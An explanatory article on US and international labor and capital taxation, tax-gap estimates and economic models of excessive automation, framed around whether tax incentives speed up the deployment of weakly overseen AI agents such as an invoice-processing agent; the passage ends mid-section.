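# Labor taxes, capital taxes and the speed at which AI agents are deployed

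## How a worker and an AI agent are taxed

Payroll and income taxes take part of a worker's wage. A firm that earns money from a machine or software pays tax on its profit, after subtracting what the machine or software cost. In the United States and many other rich countries, taxes take a larger share of wages than of income from capital, and some economists argue that this leads firms to replace people with machines even where the machine does the job no better. The same argument applies to AI systems, now that they can do some office work by themselves.

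Suppose a wholesaler needs someone to check its suppliers' invoices against its orders, query any that don't match and pay the rest. It can hire a clerk at $60,000 a year or rent an AI system to do the same work in its email and accounting software. If it hires the clerk, the wholesaler and the clerk both owe payroll tax on the wage, and the clerk also owes income tax. If it rents the AI system, neither tax applies to the fee. The AI provider pays corporate tax on any profit it makes from the fee, and the amount depends partly on how quickly it can deduct the cost of its servers and software. The provider's own staff are taxed on their wages in the usual way, but it spreads that cost over many customers. The wholesaler's corporate tax has little effect on the choice, because it can generally deduct either the wage or the fee in the year it pays.

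The AI system in this example is an AI agent, meaning that it carries out multi-step work by taking actions, not only by answering questions. The wholesaler is the deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work, as distinct from the company that built it. An agent is weakly overseen if no person or reliable monitor checks most of its actions before they take effect. The same software is closely overseen if an employee approves every payment, but weakly overseen if payments go out immediately and an accountant reviews a sample at the end of the month.

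### Three separate claims

The case for treating taxes as an AI safety issue rests on three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The oldest argument, which concerns taxes alone, is that they favor machines over people, so firms automate more than productivity warrants. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, gives effective tax rates of more than 28.5% on labor and about 5% on equipment and software. An effective tax rate is the share of the return to labor or capital that taxes take after deductions, credits and timing. The tax gap is the rate on labor minus the rate on capital.

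The tax gap does not necessarily speed up the deployment of weakly overseen agents. If the invoice agent costs $3,000 a year, the wholesaler would choose it over a $60,000 clerk with or without payroll tax, so the tax wouldn't affect when the wholesaler deploys it. Taxes matter most for tasks that cost a firm about the same whether a person or a machine does them. Even where the tax gap does lead the wholesaler to deploy the agent sooner, the wholesaler might keep an employee to approve the agent's payments. Taxes would then have sped up deployment without weakening oversight, although payroll tax also applies to that employee's wage.

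Changing taxes would not necessarily reduce risk either. A tax on all AI use applies to agents whether or not people check their work, and a deployer could make up the expense by dismissing the people who do the checking. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* covers proposals from summer 2026 that would withdraw tax breaks from data centers, tax their electricity, or tax tokens, the units of text that models process. The proposals' sponsors talk mostly about displaced workers and public revenue, and say little about oversight. Leddy also cites Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, who expected a specific tax on AI to slow adoption but doubted that it would raise enough money to ease the national debt.

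Each claim can therefore be true even if the next one is false. A tax on unchecked agents might also reduce risk in a country whose tax code treated people and machines the same, just as a pollution tax can be worthwhile where polluters aren't subsidized.

### Why speed could matter for safety

Copies of one AI agent tend to make the same mistakes, whereas clerks at different firms make different ones. If a forged invoice with a certain layout fools the agent at one firm, the same layout will probably fool it at every other firm that rents the same system, and firms with weak oversight will pay before anyone notices.

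Some deployments are also hard to undo. The wholesaler can cancel a subscription in a day, but it will need much longer to find clerks who know which suppliers regularly overcharge, particularly once it has rebuilt its accounts department around the agent.

Faster deployment also leaves less time to learn from faults, some of which are found only at the annual audit. If a fault takes a year to find and the number of firms using the agent doubles every year, twice as many firms have the fault when it is found as when it began. If the number doubles every three months, sixteen times as many do. Insurers, regulators and the agent's maker have to learn from the early cases, and in the faster scenario most firms have committed to the agent before those cases are found.

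These are reasons for caution about speed, but they don't make delay good in itself. People also pay forged invoices, and wide use reveals faults that tests miss. Slowly deploying agents that nobody checks could easily do more harm than quickly deploying agents that someone checks.

### Payroll tax and income tax

Payroll tax is a tax on wages that pays for social insurance. In the United States it funds Social Security, which covers retirement, disability and survivors' benefits, and Medicare, the health insurance program for older people. The Internal Revenue Code's *§ 3101. Rate of tax* sets the employee's share at 6.2% of wages for Social Security and 1.45% for Medicare. Employers owe the same two rates on top of the wage (Tax Notes, *Sec. 3111 Rate of tax*). The Social Security tax applies only to earnings up to a ceiling, which is $184,500 in 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's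 *2026 Update*. The ceiling rises to $192,300 in 2027, with no change in the rate, according to Blake (2026), in *Social Security change will see workers pay $484 more in 2027*. Medicare tax has no ceiling, and employees pay a further 0.9% on wages above $200,000, or $250,000 for a couple filing jointly, which employers do not match.

For the clerk on $60,000, the wholesaler owes $4,590 in payroll tax and withholds another $4,590 from the wage. If the wholesaler hired a freelancer instead, the tax would still be due, because self-employed people owe both halves, or 15.3%, as the Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet* shows. The ceiling makes the tax a smaller share of high wages. For an engineer on $250,000, the employer's share in 2026 is $15,064, about 6% of the wage compared with 7.65% for the clerk, and the rate on the last dollar is only 1.45%.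 If payroll tax encourages automation, it therefore does so less, per dollar of wages, in the best-paid jobs.

Federal income tax rates, by contrast, rise with income in steps from 10% to 37%. The tax act of July 2025 made those rates permanent, according to *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, a guide for Congress (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, 2025). The worker pays this tax, but it can still raise the firm's costs, because people decide whether to take a job based on take-home pay.

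An employer spends $107.65 to raise a worker's wage by $100, including $7.65 in payroll tax. A worker in the 12% bracket then pays another $7.65 in payroll tax and $12 in income tax, and keeps $80.35. Federal taxes take $27.30 in total, about a quarter of what the employer spends. For a worker in the 22% bracket, they take $37.30, a little over a third. Social Security contributions earn the worker a pension, so these totals overstate the burden for anyone who values that pension.

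### Corporate tax, depreciation and expensing

US corporations pay a 21% federal tax on profit. Profit is revenue minus costs, and a good deal turns on when a firm may subtract a cost. Wages and rental fees usually come off in the year the firm pays them. Equipment lasts longer, and the IRS, the US tax agency, explains that firms must generally depreciate it, which means deducting its cost bit by bit over several years. Expensing means deducting the full cost in the year of purchase. The deductions add up to the same total either way, but an early deduction is worth more, because the firm can put the tax it saves to use in the meantime. Suppose a firm buys a server for $100,000 and can earn 5% a year on its money:

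- Expensing: one deduction of $100,000 saves $21,000 in tax now.
- Depreciation: five yearly deductions of $20,000, starting now, save $4,200 each, worth about $19,090 today.

The early deduction is worth about $1,910 more, or nearly 2% of the price. If the firm could earn 10% on its money, the difference would be about $3,490.

The timing of the deduction has a large effect on the tax rate. If the firm spends $100,000 on a machine that brings in $110,000 a year later and is then worthless, expensing cuts its outlay to $79,000. Tax on the $110,000 leaves it with $86,900, which is 10% more than $79,000, so the firm earns the same return as it would with no corporate tax. If it had to wait and deduct the cost when the revenue came in, it would pay $2,100 on its $10,000 profit and earn 7.9%. Under expensing, the government in effect puts up 21% of the money and takes 21% of the proceeds. The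 effective corporate tax rate is therefore zero on an investment that is only just worth making, but a firm with unusually large profits still pays a share of them in tax.

A firm can use the deduction immediately only if it has other profits to deduct from, so a loss-making AI start-up has to carry its deductions forward to later years. Shareholders may still owe personal tax on dividends and on gains when they sell. A firm that borrows can usually deduct the interest too, which on top of expensing can push the effective corporate tax rate on a machine below zero. For larger businesses, Congress limits interest deductions to 30% of a measure of their income.

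### The US rules since July 2025

Section 168(k) of the tax code governs the expensing of equipment, known as bonus depreciation. The 2017 tax act raised the first-year deduction from 50% to 100% through 2022. The deduction then fell by 20 percentage points a year, so it would have been 40% for equipment installed in 2025 and would have ended after 2026. The July 2025 act replaced this decline with a permanent 100% deduction for property that a firm acquires after January 19, 2025, as the IRS (2026) set out in interim guidance. Property counts as acquired on the date of a binding written contract, so servers that a firm contracted to buy before the cutoff stay under the old schedule even if they arrived months later.

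The deduction covers most of the physical assets used for AI. EY's *Tax reconciliation bill released by the Senate Finance Committee* (2025), an accounting firm's review of the bill and prior law, lists the eligible property as tangible property with a recovery period of 20 years or less, along with certain off-the-shelf software. Ordinary commercial buildings do not qualify, and their owners deduct the cost over 39 years. A data center's building and its servers are therefore deducted under different rules.

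Section 174A lets a firm deduct the cost of research in the United States in the year it pays (Counsel Stack, *Domestic research or experimental expenditures*). The law counts all spending on software development as research (IRS, *Rev. Proc. 2025-28*, 2025), which matters a great deal for AI companies. From 2022 through 2024, firms had to spread domestic research costs over five years, starting from the middle of the first. A company that paid US programmers $1 million could deduct $100,000 in the first year. Now it can deduct the whole $1 million in that year. Payments to programmers abroad must still be spread over 15 years, so the first-year deduction on the same sum is about $33,000.

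The research rule makes it harder to separate a tax break for capital from one for labor. Much of the cost of software is the pay of the people who write it, so a tax break for software is partly a tax break for their work, though their pay is still subject to payroll and income tax.

Neither section directly benefits a deployer that rents its agent. The wholesaler owns no servers and writes no code, so its supplier gets the deductions. How much of the saving reaches the wholesaler as a lower fee depends on competition among suppliers.

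### Other rich countries

The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries, compares taxes on work using the tax wedge. The wedge is all the tax employers and employees pay on labor, including social security contributions, minus the cash benefits working families receive, as a percentage of labor costs. The OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* (2026) puts the average wedge for a single worker on the average wage at 35.1% in 2025. Such a worker takes home about $65 of every $100 the employer spends. Spain's figure was 41.4%, according to The Corner's *Spaniards allocate 41.4% of gross salary to taxes and contributions*.

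The tax wedge rose in 24 of the 38 countries in 2025 and fell in 11. The averages for all eight household types that the OECD (2026) tracks reached their highest level since 2018. The United Kingdom had the largest increase for the single average earner, 2.45 percentage points, partly because employers' contributions went up. Higher employers' contributions raise the cost of hiring immediately, while a rise in income tax does so only if workers manage to bargain for higher pay.

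But the wedge covers only taxes on labor. A country with a high wedge can have a small tax gap if it also taxes the returns on equipment heavily, and a country with modest payroll taxes can have a large gap if its expensing rules are generous.

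## Measurements of the tax gap between labor and capital

Economists measure the tax gap by comparing the tax rate on labor with the rate on machines and software. The rate on machines and software depends on how fast the owner deducts their cost, whether the owner borrowed to buy them and what kind of firm the owner is. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated this rate for the United States in the full Brookings paper, and much of the later debate has been about their figures.

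### The tax on a machine

The Brookings paper compares the annual return an investment earns for the firm, after depreciation but before tax, with the return investors keep after all taxes, including their own income tax. The effective tax rate is the difference as a share of the pre-tax return. If a machine earns 5% and investors keep 4.5%, the rate is 10%.

Firms don't report the return on an investment that was only just worth making, so the authors calculate it. They ask how much a machine has to earn for the firm to make up the lost value, pay its investors and pay its tax. For a corporation that raises the money from shareholders, the answer per dollar of machine is

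(r + d) × (1 − a × t) ÷ (1 − t)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, d is the share of its value that the machine loses each year, and t is the corporate tax rate. The last term, a, depends on the depreciation rules. It is the value today of the deductions from a dollar of spending, so it equals 1 under expensing and less than 1 if the firm has to wait to deduct some of the dollar.

By the paper's figures, software loses about 24.6% of its value a year, counting both obsolescence and falling prices, and shareholders require a return of 4.36% after inflation. With no tax, $1,000 of software must therefore bring in $290 a year, $246 to cover the lost value and $44 for shareholders. If the firm pays 21% corporate tax and deducts the cost in five equal yearly installments, starting immediately, the present value of the deductions per dollar of cost (*a*) is about 0.92, and the software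 must bring in $296. That leaves $50 after the loss of value, of which shareholders get $44, so the effective tax rate at the firm level is about 12%.

Under expensing, a is 1, so the two tax terms cancel and the software again has to bring in only $290, whatever the corporate tax rate. Only the shareholders' own taxes remain. The authors put these at around 15% on average, well below the top rates, partly because US households directly held only 37% of corporate stock in 2018. Much of the rest is held in funds and retirement accounts that owe no further tax.

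Debt lowers the effective rate further. If the firm borrows the $1,000 at 4.21%, the paper's figure for interest after inflation, it pays the lender $42 a year. Deducting that interest saves the firm $9 in tax, so the loan costs it $33 after tax. If the firm also expenses the software, the software breaks even at about $280 a year. It then earns $33 after its loss of value, while the lender receives $42 and the government covers the $9 difference. After the lender pays tax at the paper's average rate of about 17%, the effective rate is roughly −5%.

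Many American firms are pass-through businesses, such as partnerships, which don't pay corporate tax. Their owners report the profit on their personal tax returns instead. The Brookings paper calculates separate rates for ordinary corporations and pass-throughs, and within each for share and debt finance, then averages them according to how much each group invests. For t it uses the tax that corporations actually paid as a share of their profits, because many firms pay less than the official rate. That share fell from 35% in 2000 to 17.5% in 2018.

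### The tax on a job

For labor, the authors compare what an employer spends on a job with what the job is worth to the worker after tax. They use the full 15.3% payroll tax, since most jobs at risk of automation pay less than the Social Security ceiling. For income tax, they use the average rate among earners below the 95th percentile, about 10%. Employers also pay for health insurance and pensions, which are not subject to either tax. Earlier research suggests workers value a dollar of these benefits at about 65 cents, so the authors count the other 35 cents as a kind of tax. This adds about 3 percentage points and brings the labor rate to 25.5%.

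Their upper figure of 33.5% also includes the public support that people lose by working, which they treat as a further tax on having a job. Government spends about $4,900 a year more on a person who stops working, or roughly 8% of average pay and benefits.

The labor rate includes Social Security contributions entirely as tax, with no allowance for the pension. If workers valued these contributions at 65 cents on the dollar, like their other benefits, the rate would be 7 or 8 percentage points lower.

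### The size of the gap

"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates that the effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax act. The baseline labor rate stayed near 25.5%, so the gap grew from around 5 points to around 20. When the calculation is repeated with the depreciation rules of 2000, the capital rate falls by only about half as much. Taxes on corporate profits also fell over the period.

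Their capital tax rates are lower than those the Congressional Budget Office published in 2014, for two reasons. The budget office left out bonus depreciation because Congress might let it lapse, and it used the official corporate tax rate, while they used the tax that firms actually paid. The first reason no longer applies because bonus depreciation is now permanent. Debt has little effect on the estimate, since assuming that firms finance everything with shares raises the rate for the 2010s only from 10% to 12%.

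Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on the paper when it was published, doubted that the tax code treats capital much better now than in the early 1980s. He pointed out that from 1981 to 1986 firms had an investment tax credit as well as fast depreciation. The evidence for a trend since 2000 is therefore stronger than the evidence that today's rates are unprecedented.

### Estimates since the July 2025 act

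The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the most detailed estimates for current law. Like the Brookings paper, it estimates the tax on a new investment that is only just worth making, but it uses the official 21% corporate rate. The table shows its results for corporations. The first two columns assume the usual mix of debt and equity, with debt making up about a third.

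| Investment | Before the act, 2025 | After the act | All shares, after | All debt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −30.3% | −146.4% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

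The software figures are consistent with the formula. With share finance, expensing reduces the corporate tax to zero, leaving only the 7.8% that shareholders pay. With debt, the rate is far below zero, and lower than in the $1,000 example, because firms deduct all their interest, including the part that only makes up for inflation, while many lenders pay no tax on the interest they receive. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) explains that research gets a tax credit as well as expensing. The government therefore pays part of the cost of research.

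AI companies therefore face very low or negative tax rates on servers, software and research, while an ordinary commercial building is taxed at about the official rate. The 1.8% rate for software is nearly 24 points below the Brookings estimate of 25.5% for labor. However, the two figures come from different models, and no one has yet redone the Brookings calculation for both labor and capital under the new law.

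Other models agree on the direction of the change. *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (Brosy, Tax Policy Center) estimates that the act cut the average tax rate on new investment in 2025 by 6 percentage points for corporations and 8 for pass-throughs. The level of the rate is less certain. Under the old law, the US Treasury (2024) expected business investment to face a rate of 23.3% in 2025, while the Congressional Research Service puts the rate at 14.9% for corporations and 20% for other businesses. The estimates differ partly because the Treasury assumed that corporations finance 26% of investment with debt, while the Congressional Research Service assumed 32%.

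### Average and marginal rates

All of these are marginal rates, which measure the tax on one more investment that just breaks even. An average rate is the tax a firm pays in a year as a share of its total income, including income from machines it bought long ago. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a corporation with $150,000 of income and a $50,000 deduction. The corporation pays 21% of the remaining $100,000, or $21,000, so its average rate is 14%. Its marginal rate on the next machine could be zero, or negative if it borrows to buy the machine.

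Marginal and average tax rates can differ even for the same kind of investment. The Tax Policy Center's *How does the OBBBA reform US international taxation* (2026), the newest of the US estimates, puts the marginal rate on investment in physical assets for export at about 7% in 2026, down from 10%. It puts the average rate on export-oriented investment at 12.5%, down from 14.5%. The average is higher because some projects earn far more than they need to break even, and expensing does not exempt that extra profit.

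When a firm could as easily use a person as a machine for a task, its decision to automate depends on the marginal tax rate. The machine would earn just enough to justify its price, so the tax on that return could change the decision. The firm owes tax on the profits from its older machines whichever it chooses. Average tax rates matter more when a company expects a large profit and is deciding where to earn it, such as which country to put a data center in.

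Hiring someone is a decision about a whole job, so the tax on the whole wage matters more than the rate on the last dollar. The average income tax rate used in the Brookings paper therefore suits the question better than a marginal rate would.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing average tax rates with marginal ones. Watson, of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors lower taxes on investment, replied to the Brookings authors in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*. He cites work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that capital was taxed more heavily than labor over the 20th century, and only slightly less heavily than labor by 2018. Those are average rates, which include tax on large profits and old investments, so they are consistent with a marginal rate near zero on new software. Watson says that expensing reduces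 the marginal rate on a break-even investment to zero, which he thinks is the right result.

The same caution applies to the newest European figures. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses 2023 data to calculate average tax rates for the European Union of 37.0% on labor and 19.6% on capital. The gap was 17.4 points for the EU and ranged across countries from about 7 in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. These averages are good evidence about how tax revenue changes when income moves from workers to owners of capital, which is the question the paper studies. They are weaker evidence about incentives to automate, because a country's average rate on capital also reflects taxes on old buildings and on unusually profitable firms.

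### Timing and double taxation

*The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the 5% rate on capital is mostly an artifact of timing, because expensing only postpones tax. Zwick's earlier Brookings comment raised a related worry that the corporate tax rate used in the estimate is based on each year's revenue, which falls while temporary bonus depreciation is in force and recovers afterwards.

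Zwick's point could affect the estimates for the 2010s, but it matters much less now. The formula already includes the later taxes, because the term *a* measures the value of all the deductions over the life of the machine. Under full expensing, the corporate rate doesn't affect the result for share-financed investment. The Congressional Research Service doesn't use yearly revenue to set its corporate rate, and its figures for software and equipment are below 5%.

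Michel also points out that the government taxes corporate profit twice. The corporation pays 21%, and shareholders then pay up to 23.8% on dividends and gains, for a combined top rate of about 40%. The top federal rate on wages is 40.8%, and he cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take 17% of labor income on average. *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* (Michel, 2026), a *Washington Post* commentary published a month later, puts the average rates on both labor and capital at about half the top rates.

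Corporate profit can be taxed twice, and the Brookings and Congressional Research Service estimates both account for this. Expensing removes the corporate tax on a break-even investment, and many shareholders don't owe tax on what they receive. The 40% rate applies to profit above the break-even return that goes to a shareholder in the top bracket. Michel's low figure for labor, 17%, casts more doubt on the size of the gap. If it is right, the gap between labor and equipment is about 14 points under current law, compared with the 20 or more that the Brookings figures imply.

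Cato and the Tax Foundation both argue that expensing does not favor machines, because firms have always deducted wages in the year they pay them. This is right for the corporate tax. The tax gap between labor and capital comes from other taxes, mainly payroll and income tax on the worker. Michel accepts that the employer's payroll tax is an asymmetry, but says that workers bear nearly all of it through lower pay. In that case, a worker costs the firm hardly more than without the tax, and the tax gives the firm little extra reason to automate.

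This objection is strong, but it depends on how far wages adjust. They can't fall below the minimum wage, and they may take years to respond to a tax increase. Even where wages adjust fully, the tax leaves workers with less than firms spend on them, and some people will work less as a result. That is a drawback of taxing labor, but it differs from a firm replacing a willing worker with a machine.

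### Income or consumption as the baseline

Shortly before the Brookings paper came out, the law professor Daniel Hemel objected to the whole idea of a bias toward machines in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020). He argued that capital looks favored only if the United States ought to tax income, and that the code is biased against capital if the country ought to tax consumption.

Suppose a worker earns $100, pays $25 in tax and saves the other $75 at 5% interest, earning $3.75 after a year. Under a pure income tax, the $3.75 is new income and should be taxed at 25% like the wage, so taxing it at only 5% is a tax break. Under a consumption tax, the worker owes tax only on spending, and saving for a year shouldn't change the rate. By that standard, any tax on the $3.75 penalizes people who wait to spend, so even 5% is too much. Michel takes this second view, calling such a tax "a second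 tax on saved wages." He and Watson would both still tax profits above the ordinary return.

Hemel's argument leaves the measured gap the same but changes what it proves. In both cases the tax is 25% on the wage and 5% on the return, and a firm choosing between a clerk and a machine faces the same prices. A well-designed consumption tax would also leave a large gap by this measure, because it reduces what wages can buy and exempts the ordinary return on capital, so a gap alone can't show that firms automate too much. The Brookings paper compares actual taxes with the rates that maximize welfare in its economic model, rather than with either baseline, so its conclusion depends on that model as well as on the measurements.

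### The labor inside a machine

Hemel also argues that robots are partly a product of labor. Engineers design and build them, and the tax on an engineer's pay is often higher than the tax on the pay of the worker whose job is at risk. This argument applies even more to software. The Brookings rates leave out the tax on engineers' pay because they take the machine's price as given and cover only the tax on the return it earns afterwards.

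If half of the fee for an AI agent ended up as someone's pay, and taxes took 30% of that pay, the fee would include 15 cents of labor tax per dollar, compared with about 25 cents for the clerk. Counting the engineers would close more than half of the gap. The effect is largest when a company is deciding whether to build a system. Running another copy of a finished system takes little extra engineering, although customers' fees still have to cover the original work.

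Hemel also doubts the argument that tax law leads firms to replace workers. He does not defend low taxes on capital, and says the case for taxing it would be stronger without the claim about robots.

### A tax on the return and a tax on the whole wage

The two rates that make up the gap are also percentages of different things. The labor rate applies to everything the employer spends on the job, while the capital rate applies only to the return left after subtracting the machine's loss of value. For software, that return is a small part of the yearly cost. In the $1,000 example, switching from five-year deductions to expensing cut the effective rate from 12% to zero but lowered the yearly cost of the software only from $296 to $290, or about 2%. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service found that the July 2025 expensing rules lowered the yearly cost of using business assets by 2.3%,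 even though the rate on off-the-shelf software fell by 18 percentage points.

This helps explain why Zwick doubted that bonus depreciation could matter much when interest rates are low. If shareholders required a return of only 1%, the five-year schedule would still produce an effective tax rate of about 12%, but the tax would add little more than $1 a year to the cost of the software.

A tax on the return raises the cost of long-lived assets more, because the return makes up most of their cost. Using Brookings figures for depreciation and prices, a 20% tax on the return would raise the yearly cost of a commercial building by about 22%, compared with less than 4% for software. Abolishing the employer's half of payroll tax would cut the cost of the $60,000 clerk by about 7% if the wage stayed the same.

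## Economic models of when taxes cause too much automation

A tax gap makes machines cheaper relative to people, but much automation would be worthwhile whatever the tax rates. To judge when automation is excessive, economists need a model of how firms divide work between people and machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo built one in the Brookings paper. In their model, automation is excessive when it exceeds the level that maximizes social welfare, meaning the well-being of a typical household that works, saves and spends.

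### How firms divide tasks

The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, that together produce everything people buy. Either a person or a machine can do each task. The authors rank the tasks by comparative advantage, so tasks near 0 are those where machines are most productive compared with people, and tasks near 1 are those where people do best compared with machines. A firm uses a machine for a task if

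R ÷ m ≤ w ÷ p

R and w are the yearly costs of a machine and a worker, and m and p are the amounts of the task that each completes in a year. Because of the ranking, machines do every task below a single cutoff and people do every task above it. Economists call a task at the cutoff a marginal task, because it costs the firm about the same whether a machine or a person does it.

Taxes affect how many tasks firms automate by changing the wage, w, and the rental price of machines, R. When a tax on labor reduces take-home pay, some people work less and firms have to offer more to attract them, so w rises and firms automate more tasks. When a tax on capital reduces the return on saving, people save less and machines become scarcer, so R rises and firms automate fewer tasks.

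Suppose a worker will take a job for no less than $30,000 a year after tax. A machine that could do the same work costs $36,000 a year before tax, including $31,000 in depreciation and the $5,000 return that savers require. Without taxes, the employer would hire the worker. At the paper's rates for the 2010s, 25.5% on labor and 10% on the return to capital, the worker costs the employer $40,268 and the machine costs $36,556, so the employer buys the machine and saves $3,712. The government loses $10,268 in tax on the job and gains $556 in tax on the machine. Society is $6,000 a year worse off because it has spent $36,000 to replace work that someone would have done for $30,000.

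The example is calculated as if the employer bears the whole labor tax. In the model, workers bear part of it through lower pay, so taxes change the cost of a worker by less than the example shows.

### The best pair of tax rates

The government can't simply abolish the tax on the job, since it needs the revenue. The authors therefore look for the pair of rates that raises the required revenue at the least cost to welfare. Writing T for the tax rate on capital and L for the rate on labor, the solution is

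T ÷ (1 − T) = M ÷ e

L ÷ (1 − L) = M ÷ n − (1 − M) × f

M measures how much the government needs another dollar of revenue, on a scale from 0 to 1. The elasticity e is the percentage by which the supply of capital rises when savers keep 1% more of their return, and n is the equivalent for work. The more strongly people respond to a tax, the lower it should be. The last term, f, is a labor market friction. Bargaining and other features of the job market hold wages above the pay people would accept, so there are too few jobs even without taxes. The paper sets f at 15%, based on studies that found lasting earnings losses of 5% to 25% among workers who lost their jobs.

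If the elasticity of supply is 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, the optimal tax rates are 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labor. These rates imply that M, the term that reflects the government's need for revenue, is about 0.24. With the same M but no labor-market friction, the optimal labor rate would be about 25%, so the friction accounts for most of the difference between the two optimal rates.

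Once the government sets these rates, it has no reason to interfere with automation. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, more generally, a government that can set its other taxes well should leave firms to produce as cheaply as they can. In the example, the worker would cost $36,684 at the optimal rates and the machine $37,817, so the employer would choose the worker without any rule about automation.

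### Marginal tasks with small productivity gains

If labor taxes stay too high and capital taxes too low, some direct limit on automation improves welfare in the model. In a marginal task, the machine and the worker each cost the employer $40,268. If a person does the task, the employer loses nothing and the government collects over $10,000 in tax on the job, compared with a few hundred dollars on the machine. In the next task, the machine might save the employer $100, and in the one after that $200. As more tasks go to workers, the savings that society gives up start at zero and grow slowly, while the benefit of each additional job is large from the start.

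Moving a marginal task back to a person is beneficial only if taxes differ from their optimal rates. At the optimal rates, a little more employment is worth no more than the revenue the government would give up to create it.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with little productivity gain "so-so" automation. The economist Raghuram Rajan draws a similar distinction in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*. He argues that a firm that adopts AI because it is more productive can cut its prices and sell more, which may create jobs. He does not expect this from a firm that adopts AI only because it costs less in tax than a person.

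### An automation tax and a capital tax

A tax on all capital would also limit automation, but it raises the cost of machines even in tasks they do far better than people. More capital in those tasks helps workers. For example, if a wholesaler already uses software to match invoices to orders, faster software lets it handle more orders, and the firm may then need more people to deal with suppliers. Workers lose when the firm starts using software for a task they were doing.

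An automation tax applies only to machines or software in tasks that people could do. The model ranks tasks by how well they suit machines. The government charges only the ordinary capital tax on machines in the most suitable tasks, and adds the automation tax beyond a chosen point in the ranking. If the government can't reduce labor taxes below some floor, the best policy combines an automation tax with a capital tax below 26.65%, or possibly a capital subsidy.

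A real tax office would need to know which tasks lie just beyond that point. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a literature review, reports that some scholars doubt anyone can define or administer such a tax. The Brookings paper shows that the government could get the same result by subsidizing wages and taxing the output of the tasks it wants people to do, but it would need the same knowledge to do so.

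### The simulated gains

The paper simulates the US economy under the tax rates of the 2010s and several alternatives. It expresses welfare gains as the increase in consumption that would benefit the household just as much.

| | 2010s taxes | Optimal taxes | Automation tax alone | Automation tax and lower capital tax | Automation tax and lower labor tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor tax | 25.5% | 18.22% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.89% |
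| Capital tax | 10% | 26.65% | 10% | 8.39% | 10% |
| Automation tax | None | None | 10.15% | 12.9% | 13.07% |
| Tasks automated | 27.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 26.5% | 26.4% |
| Change in employment | – | +4.02% | +1.14% | +1.59% | +1.96% |
| Change in welfare | – | +0.38% | +0.09% | +0.14% | +0.18% |

With an automation tax of 10.15%, firms automate a task only if the machine cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. Output net of depreciation falls by just 0.10%, because firms give up only the automation that saved them little.

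Optimal taxes reduce the number of automated tasks by 4.1%, from 27.6% of tasks to 26.5%. By the paper's estimate, this means 3.3% fewer workers displaced by automation. This is a small response to a reform that more than doubles the capital tax and cuts the labor tax by more than a quarter. Most of the 4.02% rise in employment probably comes directly from the lower labor tax, because the automation tax alone cuts automation nearly as much but raises employment by only 1.14%.

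Simulations of past tax cuts give similar results. Lowering the capital tax from its 2000 level of 20% to the 10% of the 2010s raises the share of tasks automated by about half a percentage point. The 2017 tax act, modeled as a further cut to 5%, adds 0.2 points. Almost all the automation in the model would therefore have happened without the tax cuts.

Those cuts were still an expensive way to create jobs. In the model, the cuts up to the mid-2010s raised employment by 1.01% and cost the government $162,851 per job. A labor tax cut with the same total cost would have raised employment by 3.56%, at $45,954 per job.

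Automation responds so little partly because a tax on the return adds little to a machine's yearly cost. It is also because machines quickly lose their advantage as they take on tasks further up the list, so firms soon run out of tasks that a small tax change would make worth automating. The rate at which machines lose their advantage was chosen so that a 10% fall in the cost of capital lowers labor's share of national income by about 1.25 percentage points in the long run, the midpoint of estimates by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman.

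### The elasticities behind the optimal rates

The weakest number in the calculation is the estimate of how much saving responds to tax. The value used, 0.65, rests mainly on studies of wealth taxes in small European countries, which found elasticities between 0.2 and 0.65 over four to eight years. Longer-run estimates for Danish households range from 0.58 for the wealthy to 1.15 for the very wealthy, and reach 1.9 if the after-tax return on wealth is 7%. With an elasticity of 1.9 and the same M, the formula gives an optimal capital tax of about 11%, barely above the paper's estimate of 10% for the actual rate in the 2010s. In many theoretical models the elasticity is infinite, which would reduce the optimal rate to zero.

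In the paper's model, US taxes are still too high on labor and too low on capital if the elasticity is 1 or if the job market has no friction. The size of the gains from optimal taxes is less certain. If capital markets have a 15% friction, the gains in employment and welfare fall by about half. With the paper's upper figure of 33.5% for the labor tax rate, optimal taxes raise employment by 6.07% and welfare by 0.81%.

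The main simulations take the available technology as given. In an extension where companies choose what to invent, optimal taxes may no longer be enough. If past tax policy has led inventors to concentrate on replacing workers, the government may need to discourage that research for a time and subsidize inventions that create new tasks for people. The paper doesn't estimate how large this effect is.

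### Lost consumer demand

Firms could also automate too much in a country that taxed labor and capital equally. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that a firm that lays people off also leaves its competitors with fewer customers.

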